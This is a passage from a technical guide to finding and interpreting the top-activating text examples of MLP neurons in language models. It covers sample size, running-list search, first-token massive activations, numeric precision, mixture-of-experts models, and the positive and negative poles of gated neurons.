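to it. A neuron could thus have a kurtosis of 3.02, look perfectly normal, and still have a rare context that drives it several times higher than anything else.

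Gated neurons may be more sensitive to sample size than ungated ones. Suppose that the gate value and the linear value are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1. Independence is a reasonable first guess, since Gerstner and Schütze found w_gate and w_in to be nearly perpendicular in most neurons. When the gate value is large and positive, Swish(x_gate) is close to x_gate, and the activation is roughly the product of the two values. The likeliest way for the product to reach t is for both to be near √t, and the probability of that falls off roughly as

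e^(−(√t)²/2) × e^(−(√t)²/2) = e^(−t)

which is how an exponential variable behaves. Under these assumptions the expected maximum rises by roughly 40 per cent between 20 million and 10 billion tokens, even though each of the two values has only a normal tail.

For some neurons, searching more text soon stops raising the maximum activation. The dataset *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, holds 64 top examples per neuron for the language model Pythia-12B. For the first neuron of the first layer, the two highest activations are both 2.478516, one on "Tri" at the start of a text and the other on "Tri" in "the Arc de Tri". They match because Pythia runs its first MLP layer in parallel with its first attention layer, so neurons in that MLP layer receive information only about the current token. Such a neuron has at most one activation value for each token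 in the vocabulary, so its maximum stops growing once the search has found the token that activates it most.

Deeper neurons have no such short list of possible values, but their activations are still bounded. Layer normalisation keeps a neuron's input vector at roughly constant length, which caps its dot product with any fixed weight vector. Below that cap, the maximum can rise smoothly as the search finds stronger examples of a familiar context. There is reason to revise the description only when the maximum jumps because the search has found a new context.

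### Neurons that never activate

In the extreme case, the searched text contains no context that activates a neuron. Voita and colleagues studied OPT models, which use ReLU, and called a neuron "dead" if its activation was zero on every token of their text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 per cent of neurons were dead. Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

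A neuron that never activates on 20 million tokens may still activate on something. If it is silent on n independent tokens, one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it activates on fewer than about 3/n of them, because

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05.

For 20 million tokens, the limit is one activation per 6.7 million tokens. Voita and colleagues report that OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens, so a neuron just under the limit could activate about 27,000 times on the training data and still count as dead.

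They made their text several times larger for this count by adding parliamentary proceedings, court opinions, medical abstracts and questions from Stack Exchange, and they acknowledged that some dead neurons may still correspond to patterns too rare to have come up. They thought this would only strengthen their main hypothesis, that early layers dedicate individual neurons to specific words and phrases. They also found that the layers with the most dead neurons are those whose other neurons activate least often, which fits the idea that many of the dead neurons are just the ones that activate most rarely.

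The number of neurons that stay silent depends on the model's design as well as the size of the sample. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons on this text. Voita and colleagues suspect this is because it applies layer normalisation after each block instead of before.

With Swish or GELU, an activation is almost never exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a threshold before calling a neuron dead. For gated neurons, it is often more useful to check whether the sample contains enough tokens with each sign combination. In neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B, both values are negative on 17.34 per cent of tokens, according to Gerstner and Schütze, which leaves about 3.5 million tokens to search. A combination that occurs on one token in 10,000 would leave 2,000. The 16 strongest examples from 2,000 tokens are likely to be fairly ordinary, so finding no pattern among them is weak evidence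 that none exists.

### How many examples to keep

Sixteen examples out of 20 million tokens is fewer than one in a million. GLUScope's lists are less selective when counted by text. No text is repeated, so each list shows 16 of 45,734 texts, or about one in 2,900. If the search grows but the number of examples kept stays the same, the list covers a smaller share of the neuron's behaviour.

This can change what a neuron appears to do. Imagine that its activation averages 8 in one context, which occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and 12 in another, which occurs once in 10 million, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The top 16 would then be made up roughly as follows:

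| Tokens searched | Examples of the common context | Examples of the rare context |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 14 | 2 |
| 200 million | 3 | 13 |
| 2 billion | 0 | 16 |

The smallest search suggests a neuron for the common context with two stray examples, and the largest suggests a neuron for the rare one. Neither list is wrong, but the common context occurs a thousand times as often, and a reader of the third list would never learn of it. To cover the same share of tokens at 10 billion as GLUScope does at 20 million, one would have to keep 8,000 examples. (Sampling from further down the range is a cheaper remedy.)

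A longer list is also more likely to include several examples of a less common theme. If a tenth of a neuron's strongest examples share a theme, a list of 16 has a 21 per cent chance of including at least three of them, a list of 25 has a 46 per cent chance, and a list of 64 has a 96 per cent chance.

Geva and colleagues' results include real cases of this kind. They compared the next word in each of a neuron's top 50 examples with the word that its output vector most favours. One neuron favoured "jail", which came next in only 2 of the 50 examples, one of them about a man sentenced to twenty days in jail. If those two were equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking, a list of the top 16 would have had a 46 per cent chance of missing both, leaving no evidence of the connection.

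Near-copies and ties are also reasons to keep spare examples. Removing near-copies can reduce a list of 16 to a handful. Every "Tri" in the corpus gives the Pythia neuron the same activation, so if the corpus has more than 64 of them, they could fill the whole list and leave out the token with the next-highest activation. It makes sense to store a few hundred examples per neuron, read the first 20 or so, and then read a random selection of the rest. Storing more takes disk space, but if the list turns out to be too short, you have to run the model again.

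Foote and colleagues extended their lists without searching more text. They shortened each example to the few words the activation depended on, replaced the important words with likely substitutes suggested by a second language model, and kept every variant whose activation was more than half the original. This is a good way to find out how far a known pattern extends, but it is unlikely to reveal a second pattern because every variant starts from an example already in the list.

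### Checking whether the sample is large enough

Nobody knows in advance how rare the contexts that activate a neuron are, so the practical approach is to split the sample and check whether the two halves give similar results.

1. Divide the documents at random into two halves, with near-copies of a page in the same half. If one copy goes into each, the two lists will agree for a trivial reason.
2. Keep a separate top list for each half and each pole while the model runs. This adds almost nothing to the cost.
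3. Compare the activation values in the two lists.
4. Write a description from each list without looking at the other, ideally with a different person for each. Then see how well each description fits the other half's examples.
5. Enlarge the sample, tenfold if possible, and compare again.

The two maxima will differ somewhat by chance. For exponential activations and halves of 10 million tokens, the typical difference is about a tenth of the maximum, so 18 in one half and 16.5 in the other is normal. If one half reaches 30 and the other 16, and the examples above 16 all come from one kind of text, the sample is probably only just large enough to detect that kind of text. The same is probably true of a theme that occurs twice in one list and never in the other, because if a sample contains only two occurrences, both land in the same half 50% of the time.

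Foote and colleagues randomly divided each neuron's 20 Neuroscope examples into two sets of ten, built their model of the neuron from one set and tested it on the other. This tests whether an interpretation fits examples it wasn't based on. But all 20 were top results from the same search, so the test doesn't show what a second search would find. Splitting the text sample and searching each part separately could show that.

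Choi and colleagues came closer to the full check. They selected descriptions using one part of their texts, then tested 100 random neurons on another part, with a separate set of top examples. The scores (correlations between predicted and actual activations) differed by only 0.04 on average. This is encouraging for the typical neuron in a search of tens of millions of tokens, but an average over 100 neurons could hide a few whose descriptions failed completely.

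The two halves can agree even when both are missing the same context. If a context is expected to occur 0.1 times in the whole sample, there is about a 90% chance that neither half contains it, and the two lists can agree without it. This is why the last step requires a larger sample.

The larger search should be judged by whether its new examples fit the old description. Turnover among individual examples can be ignored. When a sample grows tenfold, nine-tenths of its text is new, so on average only one or two of the original 16 examples will still be in the top 16, even if the neuron has a single, simple function. The maximum is also informative. Going from 20 million to 200 million tokens raises the expected maximum by about 7 per cent for a normal variable and 13 per cent for an exponential one. For neuron 28.9766, whose earlier maximum was 18.63, a new maximum of 20 or 21 on another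 "Oh" would be unsurprising, but 35 on a different word would suggest a context that the first search had missed.

If the interpretation of a neuron is still changing at the largest search the researcher can run, they should publish the description with the number of tokens searched and the highest activation found. Anyone who later runs a larger search can then see whether it found a higher activation.

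## Running the search over every neuron

Running the model on a text produces an activation for every neuron on every token, so one search can cover the whole model. The steps are:

1. Draw texts at random from the corpus and cut each to a maximum length.
2. Convert them to tokens, usually with a special token at the start of each text.
3. Run the model on a batch of texts.
4. Read every neuron's activation on every token.
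5. Compare each activation with the neuron's two running lists, which hold the k highest and the k lowest values so far. If it belongs in a list, insert it with its position in the corpus and drop the value it displaces.
6. Discard the batch's activations and return to step 3 until the texts run out.
7. For each neuron of interest, run the model again on the texts in its lists and display the results.

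### Running lists

There are too many activations to save them all and sort them afterwards, though that would be simpler. OLMo-7B has 352,256 neurons, so 20 million tokens produce about 7 trillion activations, or 14 terabytes at two bytes each. Keeping two lists of 16 activations for every neuron takes 90 megabytes, with four bytes for each value and four for its position.

Here is the update for one neuron with k = 2, on an invented stream of five tokens:

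| Token | Activation | Two highest | Two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Oh" | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2. "," | −0.3 | 2.1, −0.3 | −0.3, 2.1 |
| 3. "well" | 0.4 | 2.1, 0.4 | −0.3, 0.4 |
| 4. "done" | −1.7 | 2.1, 0.4 | −1.7, −0.3 |
| 5. "!" | 3.0 | 3.0, 2.1 | −1.7, −0.3 |

The lists are exact, because a value discarded for falling outside the top k so far can't be in the final top k. For the same reason, several GPUs can each search part of the corpus and merge their lists at the end.

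In the toy stream, the two highest values come from the same text. To allow each text only once per list, the program first finds the text's highest and lowest activations and compares only those with the lists. Here that would leave 3.0 in one list and −1.7 in the other, with room for another text in each. This also reduces the number of comparisons from 20 million per list to one per text. But if a neuron responds to two different things in one text, the list shows only the stronger response.

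### GLUScope and the cost of a run

GLUScope follows these steps but records more. It uses 45,734 texts from Dolma, which average about 440 tokens, including an end-of-text token that Gerstner and Schütze put at the start of each. For every neuron, they sort the tokens by sign combination, because the four combinations can have different triggers, and count how often each combination occurs. Within each combination, they store the average and the 16 most extreme values of four numbers: the gate value, its Swish, the linear value and the activation. Each neuron therefore has 16 lists of 16 examples, and the whole model has about 90 million entries.

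Some of these lists duplicate others. When the gate value is positive, Swish rises with it, so both rank the tokens in the same order. When it is negative, the two lists differ, because Swish is lowest where the gate value is near −1.28, while the lowest gate values occur where the gate is most fully closed.

Recording the extra lists takes much more computing time. For their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze stored only the highest and lowest activations, which took about 25 hours on one RTX A6000 graphics card. The GLUScope record took about five days on one A100, which is generally faster. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* used much more text but took half a day.

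| Search | Tokens run through the model | What it kept per neuron | Time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstner and Schütze, 2025 | 20 million | Highest and lowest activations | 25 hours | 220 |
| GLUScope | 20 million | 16 lists of 16, counts, averages | 5 days | 46 |
| *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* | 512 million | 32 highest activations | 12 hours | 11,900 |

At the speed of the Llama search, a model of similar size would process GLUScope's sample in about half an hour, so most of the five days must have been spent on bookkeeping. Gerstner and Schütze say that better code might shorten the run.

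*Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* describes running 4 million segments of 128 tokens through the model and considering only the 96th token of each for the lists, which is partly why the search was fast. Each of the model's 458,752 neurons had 4 million candidate tokens, a fifth as many as in GLUScope, even though the model processed 25 times as much text. The number of candidate tokens is what matters when comparing searches, because it determines how often a rare context can be expected among them. A context that occurs once in 10 million tokens would be expected 0.4 times among the Llama search's candidates, compared with twice in GLUScope's sample.

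Displaying the results takes additional time. GLUScope takes 30 to 60 seconds to generate a page, so at 45 seconds each, pages for all 352,256 neurons would take about six months. The website shows only a few selected neurons, and users can generate pages for others from the stored lists. The datasets that Gerstner and Schütze have released include one for Google's Gemma-2-2B, with about 240,000 rows.

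### Which value to record

For a ReLU neuron, ranking tokens by the input to the nonlinearity or by its output gives the same top examples. The bottom examples differ because many tokens tie for the lowest output, which is zero.

For a gated neuron, even the top examples depend on whether the search ranks tokens by gate value or by activation. Suppose one token has a gate value of 6 and a linear value of 0.1, and another has 2 and 3. Their activations are about 0.6 and 5.28, so the first token ranks higher by gate value but lower by activation. Ranking by activation finds where the neuron adds most to the residual stream. The gate and linear values are still worth storing because they show how each activation came about.

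The hook names in TransformerLens, the library behind GLUScope, make it easy to pick the wrong value. The name "hook_pre" refers to the gate value, "hook_pre_linear" to the linear value, and "hook_post" to the activation.

### First tokens

The first token of a text can fill a neuron's list for reasons unrelated to the token's meaning. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream reach values in the thousands on this token. Researchers call these entries massive activations, although they are not neuron activations in the sense used here. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed each vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. In every model, over 98 per cent of the items produced massive activations in that position, but they rarely did so later in a text.

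The huge entries come mostly from the MLP of one or two early layers. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a direction that certain neurons are extremely sensitive to. In those neurons w_gate and w_in are nearly parallel, so the activation grows roughly with the square of the vector's dot product with either one. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise traces the output of such a layer to a few columns of its output matrix, each of which is one neuron's w_out. Near the end of the model, other MLP layers cancel the huge entries by adding their opposites.

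The neurons that create or cancel the huge entries can have their most extreme activations on first tokens, whatever the text. In the layers between these neurons, the huge entries dominate the first token's vector, and after layer normalisation the vector is almost the same for every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that after one early layer the direction of the first token's vector hardly depends on the input. A neuron in these layers therefore gives nearly the same activation at the start of every text. If that activation is higher than any it reaches on ordinary tokens, first tokens fill all 16 places, even if each text is allowed only once.

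The problem is easy to handle if every text starts with the same special token, as in GLUScope. A search can then leave the first position out of the lists without losing any real text. Without the special token, the problem affects the first word of each text.

Some full stops and newlines also produce massive activations, so it helps to measure the length of each token's residual-stream vector and keep a separate list of tokens where it is more than, say, ten times the layer's median. Deleting these tokens would hide part of what the neuron does. How much this matters depends on the model. In 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained, the largest residual-stream entry was 3,818 with the standard design and 520 with one that also normalised each block's output.

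### Truncation, precision and weight preprocessing

GLUScope's texts always start at the beginning of a document. The Llama search took segments from anywhere in a document, so they often begin mid-sentence. It considered only the 96th token of each segment, which gave every candidate 95 tokens of context and excluded first tokens. Considering every token from about the 33rd onwards would waste less of each segment.

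Texts in a batch have different lengths, so software usually adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. The search must ignore these tokens, or they will appear in the lists and distort the counts.

Models usually run in one of two 16-bit number formats, bfloat16 or float16. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/8, and float16 only multiples of 1/64. Sixteen examples with activations from 18 up to 19 can therefore have at most eight different values in bfloat16, and the order of tied examples is meaningless. The Pythia-12B maximum of 2.478516 is 1,269/512, which is consistent with float16, whose values between 2 and 4 are multiples of 1/512.

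Totals need more precision than single values. In float16, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so a count kept in that format would stop there. Float16 also can't represent numbers above 65,504. Layer normalisation squares its inputs, and an input of 3,818 becomes 14.6 million, so the program has to do that step in 32 bits.

Libraries often adjust a model's weights when loading it. They may fold the scale factors of layer normalisation into w_gate and w_in, which leaves the gate and linear values unchanged. TransformerLens can also subtract the average of each output vector's entries from that vector. If the model's layer normalisation removes that average anyway, this changes w_out but not the activations or predictions. OpenAI's example code for extracting GPT-2's neuron activations turns this adjustment off.

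Sign conventions matter more, because they determine which list each token goes in. In the 2025 paper, neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B has a w_gate and w_in that point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.72. GLUScope describes the two as highly similar, which they would be after flipping the signs of w_in and w_out. That flip swaps the "gate positive, linear positive" list with the "gate positive, linear negative" list, and likewise swaps the two lists where the gate is negative. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) describes later work by Gerstner and others as comparing weights with the gate's sign "gauged away". A sensible rule is to flip w_in and w_out whenever w_gate · w_in is negative, and to publish the rule along with the lists.

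### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model splits each MLP layer into many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) describes the output of such a layer in a form that comes down to this:

layer output = sum over chosen experts of (routing weight × expert output) + output of shared experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks which experts run on each token, so most expert neurons run on only some of the text. Some of these models also have shared experts, which run on every token, and the search can treat their neurons as usual. Gerstner and Schütze say that GLUScope can't be used directly on mixture-of-experts models.

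The search has to keep track of which tokens each expert received, rather than record an activation of zero for the other tokens. Those zeros would pull every neuron's average towards zero, and they would fill the list of highest values for any neuron whose activation is negative on every token its expert receives.

Each neuron also processes less text. If the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, an expert receives 1.25 million of 20 million tokens on average, and a rarely used one receives far fewer. Raising the average to 20 million would require searching 320 million tokens. It is therefore best to publish the number of tokens each expert received.

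In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron adds routing weight × activation × w_out to the residual stream. Ranking texts by activation shows what the neuron responds to most, while ranking them by routing weight × activation shows where it adds most to the stream. Storing the activation and the routing weight allows either ranking.

A theme in a neuron's top examples may also come from the router. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons in these models are less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, and describes the router as a filter that sends each expert related tokens. If an expert receives mostly Python code, every neuron in it will have a list full of Python.

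The obvious check is to compare the neuron's list with a random sample of the tokens that reached the same expert. If the two look alike, the list reveals something about the expert but little about the neuron. Researchers disagree about what the router sorts by. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites studies that link routing to the token's identity rather than the text's subject, so the check should compare individual tokens as well as topics.

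### Displaying the examples

A useful display shows the text before the token, the token, the text that came next, and the values. A display can easily show too little text on either side of the token. The Llama search gave the model 95 tokens before each candidate but displays only 32 of them, so the reader would miss a trigger 50 tokens back.

The continuation should include more than one token. In the "Oh, well" example of neuron 28.9766, a viewer that showed only one token after "Oh" would include the comma but leave out "well". GLUScope includes "well" because it shows two tokens after the one of interest.

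Colouring every token by its activation shows whether the neuron responded to one word or to the whole passage. For gated neurons, the display should also show the gate and linear values and how often each sign combination occurs, as GLUScope does in a table at the top of each page. Gerstner and Schütze plan to add each example's index in the dataset so readers can find the original document.

Several public viewers exist, most of them for older models. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), the viewer Neuroscope covers 25 models, with searches of 9 billion tokens for those trained on OpenWebText and 2 billion for those trained on the Pile. The paper's own tool, also called DeepDecipher, combines Neuroscope's texts with results from other methods and lets users search for neurons by word. In one six-layer model, a search for "apple" found eight neurons. Five responded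 to the company, two responded to the fruit, and one was ambiguous.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in its largest GPT-2 model and released a neuron viewer with the descriptions. The viewer shows texts from several ranges of activation, and the data behind it include random samples as well as top examples. A later OpenAI tool, *transformer-debugger*, also shows top examples for attention heads and autoencoder features.

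Neuronpedia, a large public site for browsing the internals of language models, is the most actively updated, but its recent releases are mostly sparse autoencoders and transcoders. It also has pages for the neurons of GPT-2 small, with a field for testing new text. One of these pages has two model-written descriptions of the same neuron, one about personal names or locations and the other about a basketball player and repeated numerals, so it helps to read the examples too. The page for a feature of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model lists the text searched as 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens from the Pile, or about 2.1 million tokens. That is a tenth of GLUScope's sample, and it comes from a different corpus than the model's training data.

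### Signs of a faulty run

A program with a mistake in it will usually still produce full lists, and some of them may even look meaningful. These are the signs to look for:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Many neurons list the same tokens at the start of texts | Massive activations on first tokens |
| No activation in a SwiGLU model is below −0.28 | The program recorded the Swish of the gate value instead of the activation |
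| The second run gives clearly different values from the stored ones | Wrong position, different truncation or a missing start token |
| Nearly all examples come from the last batch | The program resets the lists with each batch |
| The four sign combinations don't add up to the number of tokens | Padding in the counts, or totals kept in 16 bits |
| Infinite or undefined values | Overflow in float16 |

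Small differences between the first and second runs are normal, because 16-bit arithmetic can give slightly different results when the batches differ.

A neuron whose recorded activations are all zero is harder to diagnose. Neuronpedia's page for one GPT-2 small neuron has the message "all the activation values are zero". GPT-2 uses GELU, which outputs exactly zero only if its input is zero or so negative that the result rounds to zero. One can tell which by looking at the inputs to GELU. If they vary from token to token and are all strongly negative, the neuron is inactive on this text. If they are all zero or missing, the program has probably failed to record them.

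Two tests catch most other mistakes before a long run. The first is to save every activation of ten neurons on a few thousand tokens, sort them, and check that the running lists give the same result. The second is to run the program on OLMo-7B with GLUScope's published texts. The highest and lowest activations of neuron 31.9634 should be close to 3.48 and −5.12 under GLUScope's sign convention.

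## Why the largest positive and negative activations can differ in interpretability

One of a neuron's two lists of top examples is often much easier to interpret than the other. In neuron 28.9766 of OLMo-7B, for example, the "Oh" before "well" at the positive extreme made immediate sense, but the "more" at the negative extreme didn't. This is partly because the formula for a neuron treats the two extremes differently, and the difference depends on whether the neuron is gated.

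### Ungated neurons

An ungated neuron can't have a large negative activation if it uses ReLU, which never goes below zero, or GELU, which never goes below about −0.17. Ranking tokens by w_in · x, the input to the nonlinear function, still produces a list of negative values, and these may even be larger in magnitude than the positive ones. But the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream on the tokens with the most negative inputs.

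*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a clear case in a small model trained on simple stories, with about 98 per cent of its weights forced to zero during training. One neuron's input to GELU averages −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The highest inputs, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered". The lowest, between −6.4 and −7.2, occur mostly on "is" and "are".

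GELU leaves an input of 3.9 almost unchanged but turns −7.2, the input on "is", into about −0.000000000002. It turns −2.0, the input on an average word, into −0.05. The neuron therefore changes the residual stream less on "is" than on an average word, even though "is" and "are" are its strongest examples when ranked by distance from zero.

The neuron's input weights help explain the low inputs. There are 86 nonzero weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six raise the input on speech verbs, three lower it on "thought", "believed" and similar verbs, one lowers it on "would" and "could", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The researchers attribute much of the low input on "is" and "are" to the punctuation weights, because in these stories the two verbs tend to come just after a clause boundary.

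The weights that lower the input are useful because they stop the neuron from activating on "thought", which resembles "said" in many ways. A list of low inputs can therefore show what a neuron excludes, but the informative examples are words like "thought" that nearly activate it, rather than those with the lowest inputs. Once the input is below about −3, the output is practically zero, so a further fall to −7 makes no difference to the model.

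### Negative inputs that affect grammar

Small negative outputs can still matter. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested this by removing them. (A pre-activation is the input to the nonlinear function.) In each layer, they selected the 1 per cent of neurons whose inputs, after rescaling, had distributions furthest from the normal curve. They then set these neurons' negative inputs to zero and left positive inputs unchanged.

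Treating 2 per cent of neurons in this way doubled perplexity, a measure of prediction error, in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and treating 5 per cent doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Treating randomly chosen neurons the same way did far less damage. To match the effect of treating the top 1 per cent, Kong and colleagues had to treat 20 to 50 per cent of the neurons at the other end of the ranking, depending on the model.

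The two treatments also harmed different abilities. Kong and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether the models assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Accuracy fell sharply when they treated the top 1 per cent, but stayed largely intact when they treated the much larger group whose treatment raised perplexity equally. Treating the larger group did more harm on questions about science and common sense. In Llama, it raised errors by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for treating the top 1 per cent.

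A neuron in Pythia-1.4B suggests how outputs between −0.17 and zero could do this. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens whose input vectors were similar but whose dot products with w_in were far apart. In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both dot products were negative, and one was much lower than the other. Most of the pairs involved function words, such as "for" and "the". GELU turns an input of −0.7 into −0.17 and an input of −3 into −0.004, so the neuron subtracts a little of w_out on one word and almost nothing on the other. This difference is small, but it can occur often because function words are so common.

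This is good evidence that some neurons use their negative inputs, but it doesn't make the negative extremes easier to interpret. GELU maps the lowest inputs to outputs close to zero. Looking at the lowest outputs hardly helps, because every token with an input near −0.75 gives an output of about −0.17, so the order among them is close to arbitrary. For these neurons, it would be more informative to compare a sample of tokens with inputs near −0.75 against a sample with inputs below −3.

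### Two detectors in one gated neuron

A gated neuron can have large activations of either sign, and a little algebra shows what each pole responds to. When the gate value is well above zero, which researchers describe as an open gate, Swish returns it almost unchanged. The activation is then roughly x_gate × x_in. Any product can be rewritten with a sum and a difference,

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

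and putting in the two dot products gives

activation ≈ (((w_gate + w_in) · x)² − ((w_gate − w_in) · x)²) / 4.

The activation is strongly positive when x points along w_gate + w_in, and strongly negative when x points along w_gate − w_in.

We can check this on the toy neuron from the beginning, which has w_gate = (1, 1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1, −1). The sum of these vectors is (1, 2, −1) and their difference is (1, 0, 1). On the token x = (1, 1, −2), the dot products with the sum and difference are 5 and −1, which gives (25 − 1) / 4 = 6. On x = (3, −1, 2), they are −1 and 5, which gives (1 − 25) / 4 = −6. The exact activations were 5.28 and −5.28, because Swish(2) is 1.76 rather than 2.

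Squaring gives the same result for x and −x, so the formula alone would also give a large positive activation when x points directly away from w_gate + w_in. This happens in a "bilinear" layer, which multiplies the two dot products without a nonlinear function. Shazeer tested one, and it reached a log-perplexity of 1.648, slightly worse than SwiGLU's 1.636. In a SwiGLU neuron, such an x makes the gate value strongly negative and Swish brings the activation close to zero, so each pole has one direction instead of two.

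Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, arrive at the same two directions by asking which change in x would raise the activation fastest. With the gate open, the answer is approximately

x_in × w_gate + x_gate × w_in.

If the two values are similar in size, this points along w_in + w_gate at the positive pole and along w_in − w_gate at the negative pole. (Moving along w_in − w_gate raises a negative activation towards zero, while moving along w_gate − w_in makes it more negative.) They call the two directions the neuron's effective encoders. In 300 neurons sampled from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction.

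If w_gate and w_in have the same length, their sum and difference are at right angles, so the text that triggers one pole can be unrelated to the text that triggers the other. A gated neuron is therefore much like two detectors that share an output vector, which one adds and the other subtracts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found some evidence that models use both detectors. In the neuron they plot in detail, large positive and large negative activations were about equally common. They also compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are trained only on a layer's input and output vectors. Even though this training includes no information about individual neurons, in one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the neurons with at least one matching feature had a median of two, usually one for each sign.

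Some negative poles have a specific function. In layer 20 of the same model, Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoder features that peak a certain number of characters into a line. Tracking this position helps a model predict line breaks. One of these features closely follows the negative activations of neuron 4858. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units of meaning.

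### Double checking

Having two input vectors lets a neuron test for one concept in two ways. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and they explain it with three vectors in a plane:

w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1), u = (1, 1).

The vectors w_gate and w_in are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. But each has a cosine of about 0.71 with u = w_gate + w_in, the direction of the positive pole. If u represents a concept, the concept's presence raises both the gate value and the linear value.

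Having the input vectors at right angles makes a positive activation more precise, because both entries of x have to be positive, which is true in a quarter of the plane. If both vectors were (1, 0), the activation would be positive whenever the first entry was positive, which is half of the plane.

Another quarter of the plane, where the first entry is positive and the second negative, now gives negative activations. When the two input vectors were identical, the open-gate product was a square and couldn't be negative. A neuron that tests for one concept twice therefore also activates negatively, as a side effect, on text that passes the gate's test but clearly fails the other. These texts need not resemble each other.

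A neuron's positive and negative activations sometimes have related functions. In neuron 25.8607 of OLMo-7B, which activates on "Paris", both input vectors are close to the vectors of city-related tokens, though not very close to each other. From a quick look at the weights, Gerstner and Schütze suggest that when the gate's check for a city succeeds but the linear check fails, the neuron promotes readings of "Paris" other than the city, such as the French government. The neuron's negative activations would then handle exceptions to its positive ones.

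Since w_gate and w_in are close to perpendicular in most gated neurons, most of them have the geometry for two poles of similar strength.

### When the gate is closed

A neuron can still be partly active when its gate value is slightly below zero. Swish can reach about −0.28 there, so the activation can be as large as 0.28 times the linear value, with the opposite sign.

| Gate value | Linear value | Activation | Limit on its size | Effect on the stream |
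|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | None from Swish | Adds w_out |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | None from Swish | Subtracts w_out |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | 0.28 × linear value | Adds w_out |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | 0.28 × linear value | Subtracts w_out |

Positive and negative activations can therefore each come from tokens with the gate open or closed, but open-gate tokens usually fill the list of largest activations for each sign. A gate value of 6 and a linear value of 2 give an activation of about 12. With the gate closed, the linear value would have to reach 43 in magnitude to give an activation that large.

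Gerstner and Schütze point out an odd consequence of the sign change. With the gate open, a neuron whose w_out resembles its w_in strengthens whatever the linear value detects, but it slightly weakens the same thing when the gate value is slightly below zero.

In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the inputs that Kong and colleagues set to zero were gate values, so their experiment removed exactly the closed-gate contributions in the last two rows of the table. It therefore provides causal evidence that closed-gate activations matter to the model for a small share of neurons, although these activations would hardly ever appear in a list of extremes.

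### Six neurons from OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze looked closely at six neurons in the last four layers of OLMo-7B. They report that one extreme is often much larger than the other, and that the larger one is often easier to interpret. The second column below gives the word that the neuron promotes at one extreme and suppresses at the other.

| Neuron | Word | Largest positive activation | Largest negative activation | Ratio of sizes | Cosine of w_gate and w_in (c) | (1 + c) / (1 − c) |
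|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | 13.75 | −2.25 | 6.1 | 0.53 | 3.2 |
| 28.9766 | well | 18.63 | −3.66 | 5.1 | 0.48 | 2.8 |
| 31.9634 | again | 5.12 | −3.48 | 1.5 | −0.72 | 0.17 |
| 29.10900 | these | 12.79 | −2.18 | 5.9 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 30.10972 | when | 2.67 | −6.14 | 0.43 | −0.45 | 0.38 |
| 29.4180 | there | 14.41 | −2.31 | 6.2 | −0.03 | 0.95 |

The larger extremes mostly make sense:

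- The activation of 13.75 is on a line break after the description of an e-book, and the next word is "Reviews".
- The activation of 14.41 is on the "or" of "here or there".
- The activation of 12.79 follows "social media tools change and come and go at the drop of a hat". The text continues with a full stop, but "these days" would have fitted. Both input vectors of this neuron respond to predictions such as "today" and "nowadays", and to the absence of "these".
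- The activation of −6.14 is on the "at" of the spam passage described earlier, where the neuron promotes "when".

The smaller extremes vary in interpretability. Neuron 29.10900 has its largest negative activation on the French "et" in "la couleur de sa robe et le", where suppressing the English word "these" seems pointless. Neuron 30.10972 has its largest positive activation on the full stop after "Take pleasure in the rest of the new year".

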